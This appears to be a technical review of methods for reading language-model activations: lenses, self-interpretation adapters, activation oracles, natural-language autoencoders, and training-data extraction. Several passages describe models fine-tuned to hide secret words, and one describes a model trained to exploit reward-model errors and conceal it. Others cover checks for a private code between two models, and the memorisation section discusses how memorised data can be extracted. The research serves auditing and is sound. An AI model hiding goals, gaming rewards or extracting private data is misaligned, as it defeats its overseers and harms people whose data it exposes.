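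| People | Loops | B after first loop | B after last loop | Largest lead of A over B | Highest score on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 | 5.67 | 8.93 | 0.69 | −9.57 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2.32 | 8.93 | 0.70 | −4.76 |
| 50,000 | 4 | 1.21 | 8.93 | 0.39 | −2.34 |
| 50,000 | 8 | −0.09 | 8.93 | 0.38 | −1.47 |
| 100,000 | 4 | −0.11 | 8.93 | 0.21 | −1.41 |
| 100,000 | 8 | −0.56 | 8.93 | 0.21 | −1.10 |

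The lenses worked on people they had not been trained on. A's lead over B was small, at most 0.017 bits after the last loop. The lead was largest with the fewest people, which fits slight memorisation, since 12,000 people are easier to memorise than 60,000.

The scores on C are so low because the lens assigned high probability to wrong values. With 20,000 people and four loops, even its best score means it gave the correct value about 1/760 of the probability that a uniform guess would. A trained lens can therefore output a specific birthplace for someone the model has never learned about. The researchers can see this in group C only because they know who is in it.

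#### Depth and load

When the models stored facts about more people, the facts became readable in later loops, although the final scores were almost identical. In the four-loop models, the score on B reached 95% of its final value after 2.0 loops for 20,000 people, 3.0 for 50,000 and 3.8 for 100,000. In the eight-loop models, it took 3.9, 5.5 and 6.7 loops. A readout of the 100,000-person models after the first loop would have found nothing, even though the weights contained the facts.

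This delay depends on how the models were trained. In eight further models, Massoli and colleagues trained the output after every loop, with a separate normalisation for each, and nearly all the information became readable after the first loop. The extra loops therefore weren't necessary for recall. Models with standard training used them because only the output after the last loop was trained.

Heavier loads still took longer when the lens was restricted, so the delay was not just a result of giving the lens too much freedom. An unrestricted lens has 37,056 parameters per loop, while a lens whose matrix is the identity plus a rank-16 correction has 6,336. The restricted lenses scored up to 2.1 bits lower on some attributes in the early loops, but the final scores barely changed.

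On the same vectors, the fixed readout scored far lower than the trained lens in the early loops. After the first loop, it scored between −94.1 and −1.2 bits for the eight comparison models trained the standard way, while the lens scored between −0.6 and 5.3 bits. The two methods gave much closer estimates of when recall was nearly complete. The fixed readout reached 95% of its final score 0.1 to 0.2 loops after the lens with 100,000 people, and 0.6 to 0.9 loops after it with 20,000 people.

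In ordinary transformers without loops, facts became readable even later. In models with 44 or 88 separate layers, the lens reached half its final score only after 81% to 99% of the layers, compared with 23% to 65% of the total depth in the looped models. Each comparison is based on a single run. All the models were also small and trained on synthetic text, so these percentages can't be used to choose which layer to read in a large language model.

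#### Intermediate answers that the model uses

Massoli and colleagues also studied a looped model that answers questions by following a chain of relations from one invented entity to the next. The model receives the starting entity and the relations, and is trained only to predict the last entity. At the position of the answer, the fixed readout rarely ranked an earlier entity first. It did so in at most 6.7% of chains, not counting the entity just before the answer. Linear probes trained on vectors throughout the chain recovered the intermediate entities in the correct order. The probes read more positions than the fixed readout, which may explain part of this difference.

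An intervention showed that the model used the information the probes had found. The researchers took the part of the vector that the probes used to identify the current entity and replaced it with the same part from another chain. Between the second and fifth loops, this changed the final answer to the one that followed from the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases. Replacing a random part of equal size produced this change in 10% to 21% of cases. When the other chain had reached the same entity by a different route, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. Most of these steps could not be identified from the word list at the answer position alone.

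### From words to sentences

Even a lens with the right coordinates can only rank single tokens. In Oskin's model, most feed-forward units responded selectively to some feature, but only about half had an output that the lens could translate into a recognisable category of words. Abstract features in the middle layers were the hardest to name, and describing them may take a phrase or a sentence.

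*SelfIE* (2024) uses the language model itself to describe a recorded vector, without any training. The researcher records the vector in one run and inserts it at the position of a placeholder in a second run, whose prompt asks what the placeholder means. The model then completes the sentence as if it were explaining a word.

*Patchscopes* (2024) generalises the procedure. It specifies where the vector comes from (prompt, position, model and layer), where it goes (the same four choices), and what function transforms it on the way. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector is inserted unchanged at the final layer of the same model. Inserting the vector at an early layer instead lets the later layers process it again, which makes longer answers possible.

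SelfIE's output depends heavily on the length of the inserted vector, although the paper presents the method as able to interpret any concept at any level of complexity. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that different vectors need different lengths and that most work only within a narrow range. Outside that range, the model writes a fluent description of something else.

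#### Training a small adapter

Pepper and colleagues keep the language model frozen and train only the function that transforms the vector. In this case an adapter is a map applied to an activation, not a weight update like LoRA. Their simplest useful version is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ a vector. For Llama-3.1-8B this has 4,097 parameters. A larger version adds a low-rank matrix, and the full-rank version, $f(h) = Wh + b$, has about 16.8 million parameters. Training makes the model more likely to write the known description of each vector.

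The training vectors came from two sources. For one set, the researchers ran prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" for nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, recorded an activation for each and subtracted the average. The other vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a fixed set of directions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. A language model had already written a short description of each direction, based on text where the direction was active.

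On Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter scored 69.7% on dictionary directions it was not trained on, compared with 48.1% for untrained SelfIE. The researchers ask the model to write very short conversations that fit a description, and the score is the share of these in which the direction becomes active anywhere, even weakly. A description can therefore score well even if it is incomplete or contains false facts.

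The original descriptions scored 50.0%, or 60.4% with five paraphrases added. So the adapter did better than the descriptions it had learned from, probably because it averaged out errors in individual ones. In an example that Pepper and colleagues chose for its contrast, the original description of a direction was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which scored 2%. Untrained SelfIE described a small hill, an alarm or a formal meeting, depending on the vector's length. The adapter's descriptions were about functions that respond to events in code, and scored 98% to 100%. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter again outperformed untrained SelfIE, with 38.9% against 28.5%, but not the original descriptions with paraphrases, which scored 39.1%.

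Each method had six attempts at describing each direction. The researchers chose the best description using the same kind of test they then used to score it on new conversations. Someone with an arbitrary activation has no dictionary direction to test descriptions against, so they would have to choose one without such a test.

The choice matters because one direction can receive very different descriptions. For one direction in the 70B model, an adapter generated both "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" and "Windows operating system release history and timeline". The broad description worked well for recognising text that activates the direction, but using it to produce such text never succeeded. The narrow description had a perfect score for producing such text and zero for recognising it.

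#### What the adapter contributes by itself

Pepper and colleagues gave adapters a vector of zeros as input, which left only $b$. An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics still produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". This answer is specific and looks like a successful readout, although the input contained no information.

In training on dictionary directions, adding $b$ produced about 85% of the best adapter's reduction in loss. Much of this reduction probably came from matching style, because the loss falls whenever the model writes in the form of the training descriptions. In a separate test, the researchers put all the training descriptions in capital letters. The adapter then almost always wrote in capitals when the inserted vector was short and almost never when it was long. Its descriptions were most accurate at intermediate lengths of the vector. A low loss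 is therefore weak evidence that an adapter reads the vector.

The adapters were also useful on ordinary activations. Pepper and colleagues took 500 prompts like "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", which Llama-3.1-8B could complete without naming the author. They searched the descriptions of its activations for the missing link, here Plato. Descriptions from the adapter trained on Wikipedia topics mentioned the link for 91.0% of the prompts, compared with 56.4% for untrained SelfIE. But each prompt had about 6,400 descriptions, from every layer and 20 token positions, and a single mention counted as a success. Even on prompts where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of the adapter's descriptions mentioned the link, so someone who didn't already know it would have to pick it out from everything else in the descriptions.

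### Moving between activations and static directions

Pepper and colleagues also tested each type of adapter on the other type of vector, using Llama-3.1-8B. For the two dictionaries, Llama Scope and Goodfire, the table uses the same score as before. For Wikipedia topics, it gives the share of vectors for which the right topic, out of nearly 50,000, was the closest match to at least one of six descriptions.

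| Adapter | Trained on | Llama Scope directions | Goodfire directions | Wikipedia activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained SelfIE) | – | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| $\alpha h + b$ | Llama Scope directions | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| $\alpha h + b$ | Goodfire directions | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| $\alpha h + b$ | Wikipedia activations | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Full-rank | Wikipedia activations | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |

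The simple adapters transferred to some extent both ways. Training on activations helped with static directions that were not in the training data. In the reverse case, an adapter trained on dictionaries rarely identified the exact topic, though its descriptions were often roughly on topic. It ranked the right topic among the 100 closest for 43% to 45% of vectors, compared with 17% without training.

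The full-rank adapter was the best on its own data but worse than no training on both dictionaries, probably because more than 90% of the variation in the Wikipedia vectors lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions. Training gave the adapter little information about how to treat the other dimensions, and dictionary directions use nearly all 4,096. The simple adapter treats every direction alike, so it can't learn to favour those 200.

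When the researchers instead trained a full-rank adapter on dictionary directions, it memorised them, with a loss of 0.64 on the training set but 1.74 on new directions. A low-rank adapter with about 3% as many parameters reached 1.62 on new directions. Extra capacity therefore helps only when new vectors resemble the training vectors. Activation Oracles, which fine-tune the reading model itself, scored slightly higher than the best of these adapters on Goodfire directions. On the Wikipedia topics, they scored about the same before any selection among several attempts.

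### When a fixed readout is the better choice

Near the output, the logit lens directly estimates which words a vector will make more likely, and the corrections that a trained lens learns matter least. The logit lens is also the natural choice when a memory's designer has copied the values from the unembedding matrix, as Wind did.

A fixed readout is also safer when the available training examples are unlike the vectors being read. The full-rank adapter, a trained decoder, performs badly outside its training data, even though its descriptions remain fluent. Fixed readouts also make errors, but not because of unsuitable training examples.

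The choice between a fixed readout and a trained decoder matters most when the aim is to show that a vector contains a particular fact. The logit lens has no fitted parameters in which to store "Paris", so if that word ranks first for France and not for other countries, the lens cannot have learned it from training examples. The comparison with other countries is essential because the lens always ranks some word first. Failure to find the content in the middle layers is much weaker evidence, since the vector may encode it in other coordinates. Vocabulary projection of parameters has the same weakness.

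Untrained SelfIE has no fitted parameters either, but its output is weaker evidence of what the vector encodes. The language model that describes the vector has its own stored information about who wrote *The Republic*, so it may output "Plato" even if the vector doesn't encode it.

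## Whether a decoder reads the activation or supplies the answer itself

Training the model that describes an activation makes its answers more accurate than those of untrained SelfIE, but doesn't show where the answers come from. The activation may contain the answer, or it may contain little more than the prompt, which the describing model recovers and then answers using knowledge in its own parameters.

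### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, called the decoder, to answer questions about the original model's activations. A typical training conversation starts with an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and then asks an ordinary question, such as what colour the sky is. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the conversations, and also wrote questions and answers about how the assistant would behave. The researchers ran the original model on each conversation, recorded its residual-stream vectors at layer 15 and inserted them into the decoder at layer 0. The decoder learned to predict the answer from these vectors and the question, without seeing the conversation's text. The dataset had 16,732 examples.

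Vectors recorded over the instruction's tokens would let the decoder read off the instruction. Pan and colleagues therefore withheld those vectors in some examples and kept only the ones from the later message, where attention had copied traces of the instruction. This also allowed a harder test, in which they told the model to pretend to be a particular scientist and gave the decoder only the vectors from the user's messages. The decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the user's messages and the model's replies.

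The decoder was also tested on facts. Given the vectors from "players such as LeBron James" and a question about his sport, it should answer "basketball". Its accuracy averaged 70% over six types of fact, compared with 32% for Patchscopes, which needs no training, and 38% for linear probes trained on each type.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extend this method to more varied training data. They give the oracle a prompt with a layer number, one placeholder for each recorded vector, and a question. At the oracle's second layer, they add each vector to the residual stream at its placeholder, using the same formula that *LoRAcle* uses for directions from weights. Replacing the stream's vector instead, as in LatentQA, made the activations grow too large during training.

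The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about system prompts, from Pan and colleagues' dataset;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded ones.

The vectors come from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the original model. Researchers can then apply the oracle, without training it further, to fine-tuned versions of that model. It recovers some content that exists only in the fine-tuned weights, including the secret words of some Taboo models. Token prediction is useful because any text can supply examples, but it also trains the oracle to reconstruct nearby text, a shortcut that makes its other answers hard to interpret.

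### Scoring a description by rebuilding the activation

Question-answering decoders need training questions with known answers, and nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description, and the reconstructor receives only the description and outputs an estimate $\hat h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

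$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor is a copy of the original model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the reconstructor's last vector represents a prompt with a description inside, not the original text, so a learned linear map has to convert it. The reconstructor trains by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more probable when they lead to better reconstructions.

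Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had read the text and listed the features a language model would use to predict the next words. This training gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The summaries' style persisted throughout training, and some of Claude's assumptions about what language models represent may have persisted too.

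The training objective doesn't require a description to be true. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA named a historical source that the text never mentions. Its claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than its claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that the same training method produced descriptions with increasingly many unsupported details.

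A high reconstruction score can also be misleading because activations resemble one another. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this by measuring the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations, called the floor:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

If the similarity is 0.9 with the right activation and 0.8 with wrong ones, the corrected score is only 0.5. The paper also compares the original reconstructor's scores with those of an independent one, since the original and the model that writes the descriptions were trained together and could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

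Even an accurate reconstruction may show only that the description identifies the activation, not that it includes the property a researcher wants to know. Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

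Editing a description tests its meaning more directly. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme to match the edit about half the time, so the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect behaviour. The result supports the description's claim about the planned rhyme, but adding a "mouse" direction might also make the word more likely in a model that had planned nothing.

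### Three experiments on privileged information

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) calls information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states can reveal it but the prompt can't. A decoder that recovers "LeBron James" from the activation and supplies "basketball" from its own parameters answers correctly but conveys no privileged information. The paper reports three experiments that test how much of the decoders' success could come from knowledge in their own parameters.

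#### Answering from the text alone

They repeated the test on six types of fact with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. As a baseline, they gave the same models the original phrase and the question as text, with no activations.

| Method | Input besides the question | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | Vectors from all tokens | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | One vector | 38% | 27% |
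| Ordinary model | The phrase as text | 64% | 68% |

The text-only baseline equalled or beat both decoders on average. The LatentQA decoder may still have used facts in the activations, but the benchmark can't show whether it did, because the decoder has much the same general knowledge as the model it reads and could have answered from its own.

#### Reconstructing the text first

The text-only baseline receives the prompt itself, but a decoder could answer from the prompt only if the activations preserve it well enough. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from Llama's layer-15 vectors. An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and scored 64% on average, the same as the LatentQA decoder.

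With only one vector, the best of these two-step systems averaged about 30%, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes inserted the vector at every layer in turn and was scored as correct if any of the resulting answers was right. With a single attempt, it averaged about 10%.

#### Facts that only the target model has learned

The first two experiments show that the shortcut is possible, but not that decoders take it. For the third experiment, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people with attributes such as a country and a favourite food. They trained the target model, but not the decoder, on biographies of these people. In one version, the people's attributes fitted stereotypes associated with their names. Another version shuffled the attributes, and a third used invented attribute values.

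With stereotypical attributes, the LatentQA decoder gave the right country for 72% of people and the right board game for 42%. With shuffled attributes, it got 1% of the board games, 3% of the foods and 8% of the sports right. With invented values, neither it nor Patchscopes got anything right. When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the decoder's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones. This is strong evidence that the decoder was recovering people's names and guessing their attributes from them.

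The decoders might also have failed because the activations didn't contain the attributes. Li and colleagues checked this with a larger set of people and at most ten possible values per attribute. A linear probe tested on people outside its training set averaged 25% accuracy, with chance at 10%. The activations therefore contained some information about the attributes, but a LatentQA decoder scored zero even after training on biographies of such people.

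However, 25% is a low score too, so the activations probably didn't contain most of the facts in an easily readable form. The main scores also average over layers 1 to 15 of the target model. Massoli and colleagues found that in small models, facts often become readable only in late layers, so some of these activations may have come from layers that were too early. The experiments are strong evidence against the benchmarks and these decoders, but they don't rule out that another decoder could read stored facts.

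### Replies and better tests

Karvonen and colleagues recreated the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. They ran the fine-tuned models on "My name is" followed by a name, and asked the oracle about the person. Their oracles for open models averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%, with no clear difference between training mixtures. Because the attributes were shuffled, an oracle could not answer just by recovering the name. The improvement over the untrained decoder is therefore evidence that the oracle read something fine-tuning had stored, though it usually failed. The fine-tuned models themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts.

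Another way to rule out the shortcut is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran three Taboo models with different secret words on identical text, applied the same verbalizer to each, and got three different answers. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer each time, so the differences must come from the models' activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, apply this idea more directly by subtracting the original model's activations from a Taboo model's and having the NLA describe the difference. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the models.

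*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that, under its definitions, a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only for fine-tuned secrets like these. A result in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) might seem to conflict with this. Qwen3-8B identified attributes such as the native language of an essay's author more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking the question.

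The two claims are compatible because only the first assumes a perfect reader. The essay contains all the evidence about its author's native language, but Qwen3-8B didn't fully use it when asked. An NLA can therefore be useful even if it conveys nothing beyond what's in the text. The result doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B worked out the native language while reading or whether the trained verbalizer inferred it from traces of the wording. A model trained to predict the same attributes from text would be a fairer comparison.

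*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of publicly released oracles to text reconstruction. It also finds that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that they invented details when pressed to be specific. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded by changing the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

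Using these questions instead of Pan and colleagues' dataset raised the oracle's score on a new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With more layers, stronger injection and training text written by the target model, the score reached 0.435. But oracles trained on a separate set of difficult tasks never beat simple linear probes on those tasks.

Some poor results also came from the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. The oracle had read the information from the activation, even though its yes-or-no answers didn't reflect it.

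### Why activations reveal so much of the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in 2025 that a decoder-only transformer, the type that predicts text from left to right, is almost certainly injective. This means that no two different prompts produce the same vector at the last token. Their proof assumes that

- the prompts have a limited length;
- every component is an analytic function, one that a power series describes around each point, which includes the common GELU function but not the sharp-cornered ReLU;
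- the starting parameters are random draws from a continuous distribution, and training takes a finite number of gradient steps.

For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, consider the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the parameters $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert h(s;\theta) - h(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Since some choice of parameters separates the two prompts, $g$ isn't zero everywhere, so randomly chosen parameters make it zero with probability 0. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that this happens for at least one pair is also 0. The proof then shows that gradient steps can't move the parameters to a point where it happens, except from a set of starting points that also has probability 0.

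The researchers also gave an algorithm for recovering the prompt from the vectors at every token. The vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the algorithm can work from left to right, trying each vocabulary item in the next position until the model produces the recorded vector. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $V$, this takes at most $TV$ attempts instead of $V^T$. The algorithm requires the model's weights and precise vectors from all positions. LatentQA decoders also receive vectors from many positions, and each vector tends to strongly reflect its own token, which helps explain why Li and colleagues could reconstruct prompts so well.

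Recovering text from a single vector is much harder. *Rep2Text*, a 2025 paper, trains an adapter that converts the last token's vector into input for a second language model, which writes out the prompt. On average, the method recovered more than half of the information in 16-token passages. With longer passages, it recovered a smaller share of the tokens but still preserved the general meaning.

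#### What exists in principle and what a decoder can extract

Badger's decoders recovered only about 5% of a 512-token input from the final vector. This is consistent with the injectivity proof, which guarantees that different prompts produce different vectors but sets no minimum distance between them. Two vectors may differ only in a distant decimal place, a difference that rounding could erase and a trained decoder would be unlikely to use. The proof also covers untrained models, and Badger's untrained model was no easier to decode than his trained one.

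Prompt length also affects how much a decoder can recover. With a vocabulary of 50,000, specifying 16 arbitrary tokens takes about 250 bits, while 512 tokens take about 8,000. A vector with thousands of dimensions could hold either amount, but training to predict the next token rewards a model only for keeping what helps with later predictions. The model would therefore tend to keep the topic and recent words in a form that is easy to read, but not the exact wording of an early sentence. So an activation can mathematically determine the whole prompt even if one decoder recovers only the gist from it and another recovers almost nothing.

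*InversionView*, a 2024 paper by Huang, Panwar and colleagues, makes the required precision explicit. It describes the information in an activation $h$ by the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation:

$$B_\varepsilon(h) = \{x : D(h, f(x)) \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If $f$ is injective, a tolerance of zero leaves only the original prompt in the set. With a larger tolerance, comparing the inputs in the set shows which details barely affect the activation. For example, in a small model trained to count a character, the inputs in the set may have the same count but differ in the order of their characters.

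A trained decoder proposes inputs, and the researchers run the original model on each one to check whether its activation is close enough to the target activation. This check rejects invented inputs, whereas an invented statement from an oracle may go unnoticed. The decoder can still miss inputs that would pass. The method returns inputs rather than facts, so a person has to work out what the inputs have in common.

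### An oracle that learns not to report a word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies were cooperative and gave hints, while others were strict and refused to reveal the word. The researchers then trained oracles on activations from each copy and from the original model, using the same training tasks.

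The effect was clearest in cooperative models fine-tuned only on the word game. The last column counts both exact answers and answers close in meaning.

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or close |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on strict models, and the differences were smaller. The blind spot depended on the word, not the model. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a moon model did the reverse.

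Information about the hidden word seems to have reached the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's late-layer activations could still identify the word well above chance, although the probe may have detected which fine-tuned model supplied the vectors rather than the word itself. Removing the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability. In this study the vectors entered the oracle at layer 18, so these were also the first layers to process them.

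Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the exact cause. One plausible explanation is that nearly all the training activations contain a trace of the word, but the trace never helps answer a training question, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The oracles started from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so they can't have inherited a tendency to avoid the word. The experiments cover only one base model and five words, and don't show whether oracles develop similar blind spots for more complex secrets.

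A reader that starts as a copy of the model under investigation has the opposite problem, because its own weights may already contain the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit these errors and hide this. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, even though the NLA's own training text didn't mention it. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights also contained information about the study. The finding was useful for the audit, but the name may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation.

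### Controls for any readout

No single control covers all of these errors, but most need only a few extra runs.

- Give a model with comparable training the prompt as text, without the activation. If it does as well, the test can't show that the decoder reads anything beyond the prompt.
- Keep the prompt and question the same, and compare models that have learned different facts, ideally random ones. Different correct answers can't then come from the text or from general knowledge.
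- Run the swapped-input control, with any list of candidate answers held fixed, as in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). Include activations from models that never learned the content, and count how often the decoder reports it anyway.
- Ask several times. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among 20 answers was the best guide to confidence when the oracle wrote freely. Agreement doesn't rule out a guess based on a name, however, because the decoder may make the same guess every time.
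- Before treating silence as evidence of absence, check that the decoder can report the same kind of content when a researcher has planted it. Compare it with a linear probe and with an oracle trained on a different model.

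## Recovering content by generating from the model

Decoding an activation requires an input that makes the model retrieve the content. With such an input, a researcher can also let the model generate the answer, which requires no decoder.

### The case for running the whole model

Given ordinary text such as "The capital of France is", the earlier layers compute the keys that later weights respond to, so the person prompting the model doesn't need to know what the keys look like.

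The layers also combine their outputs in the right order. This matters for content like the layer 10 vector in GPT-2 small, which had its effect only once it was part of the residual stream.

At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the result into words. The model adds each token it writes to its own input, so the answer so far becomes a cue for the rest. A short opening can therefore lead to a much longer passage.

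An outside reader has to learn from examples which keys the weights respond to, how the layers' outputs interact, and which words the final vector stands for. This is hard even for tiny networks, where Kabra and colleagues' reader needed ordinary code to chain its matrix multiplications.

The argument assumes that somebody can find a cue that retrieves the content and can run enough attempts for it to work. This assumption can easily fail. With Chen and colleagues' updates, direct questions retrieved every test fact, but general questions retrieved only 2 in 100. The assumption can also fail if nobody knows how a stored passage begins, if the model reproduces the passage only once in a billion attempts, or if it has learned not to output it.

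### Prefix, continuation and number of attempts

Most measurements use the simplest kind of cue, the beginning of a text from the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues developed much of this method. In 2019 they planted unique sequences, called canaries, in a model's training data and measured how highly the model ranked each canary among alternative sequences. In 2022 they prompted models with opening passages of 50 to 500 tokens from real training text and counted how often the models continued them correctly.

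In a test called discoverable extraction, the researcher splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and has it pick the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). The text counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly. The prefix and suffix are usually 50 tokens each, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

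Greedy decoding can miss text that the model would often produce when sampled. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. At one position in the suffix, the correct token was only the second most probable. Greedy decoding took the most probable token instead and never returned to the original text. Yet the complete suffix had a probability of 16.2%, so sampling would produce it about once in six attempts.

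Hayes and colleagues therefore count successes over several attempts. Let $p$ be the probability that one random sample reproduces the suffix, and $q$ the probability of success that the researcher wants. One sample misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The researcher needs

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge q, \quad\text{so}\quad (1-p)^n \le 1-q$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \le \ln(1-q)$. Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by $\ln(1-p)$ reverses the inequality:

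$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.95$, this is $-2.996 / -0.01005 = 298.07$, so the researcher needs 299 samples. The text first appears at sample 100 on average, but a researcher who stops there has only a 63% chance of having seen it. When $p$ is small, a 95% chance of seeing the text requires roughly $3/p$ samples.

#### Computing the probability without sampling

Nobody has to draw 299 samples to find out that $p$ is 0.01. If the researcher already has the suffix $y_1, \dots, y_k$, its probability after the prefix $x$ is the product

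$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{k} \Pr(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model processes the prefix and suffix together in a single run, which gives the probability of each suffix token conditional on all the tokens before it. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by also drawing 1,000 samples for each, and the two methods agreed. The calculation requires the probabilities of individual tokens, which anyone can get from a model with published weights but a chat service may not provide.

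Long suffixes have low probabilities even when the model predicts each word well. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This probability also depends on the sampling rule. Many studies sample only from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step. If any correct token falls outside those 40, the suffix's probability $p$ is exactly zero, and no number of samples will produce it.

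#### Checking a suspected text and finding an unknown one

A researcher can check a suspected 100-token passage by running the model once. To find the same passage by sampling, when each 50-token continuation has a probability of $p = 0.01$ of matching the real text, the researcher would generate 299 continuations, or about 15,000 tokens. About three of the continuations will match. The other 296 may be just as fluent, and the researcher can't tell from the output which ones are real.

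The searcher also needs the prefixes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that extracting a book in 50-token pieces would require already having half of it. Success in such a test is good evidence that the model stores the text, but it doesn't show that someone without the text could recover it.

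Memorised content is easier to find in a model's output when someone can check it independently. A thief can test whether a credit card number works, for example, so one correct number among many wrong ones is still useful. For ordinary text, the searcher needs another way to sort the output. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised, for instance because the model gave them unusually high probability. They confirmed that 604 of these, about a third, came from the training data.

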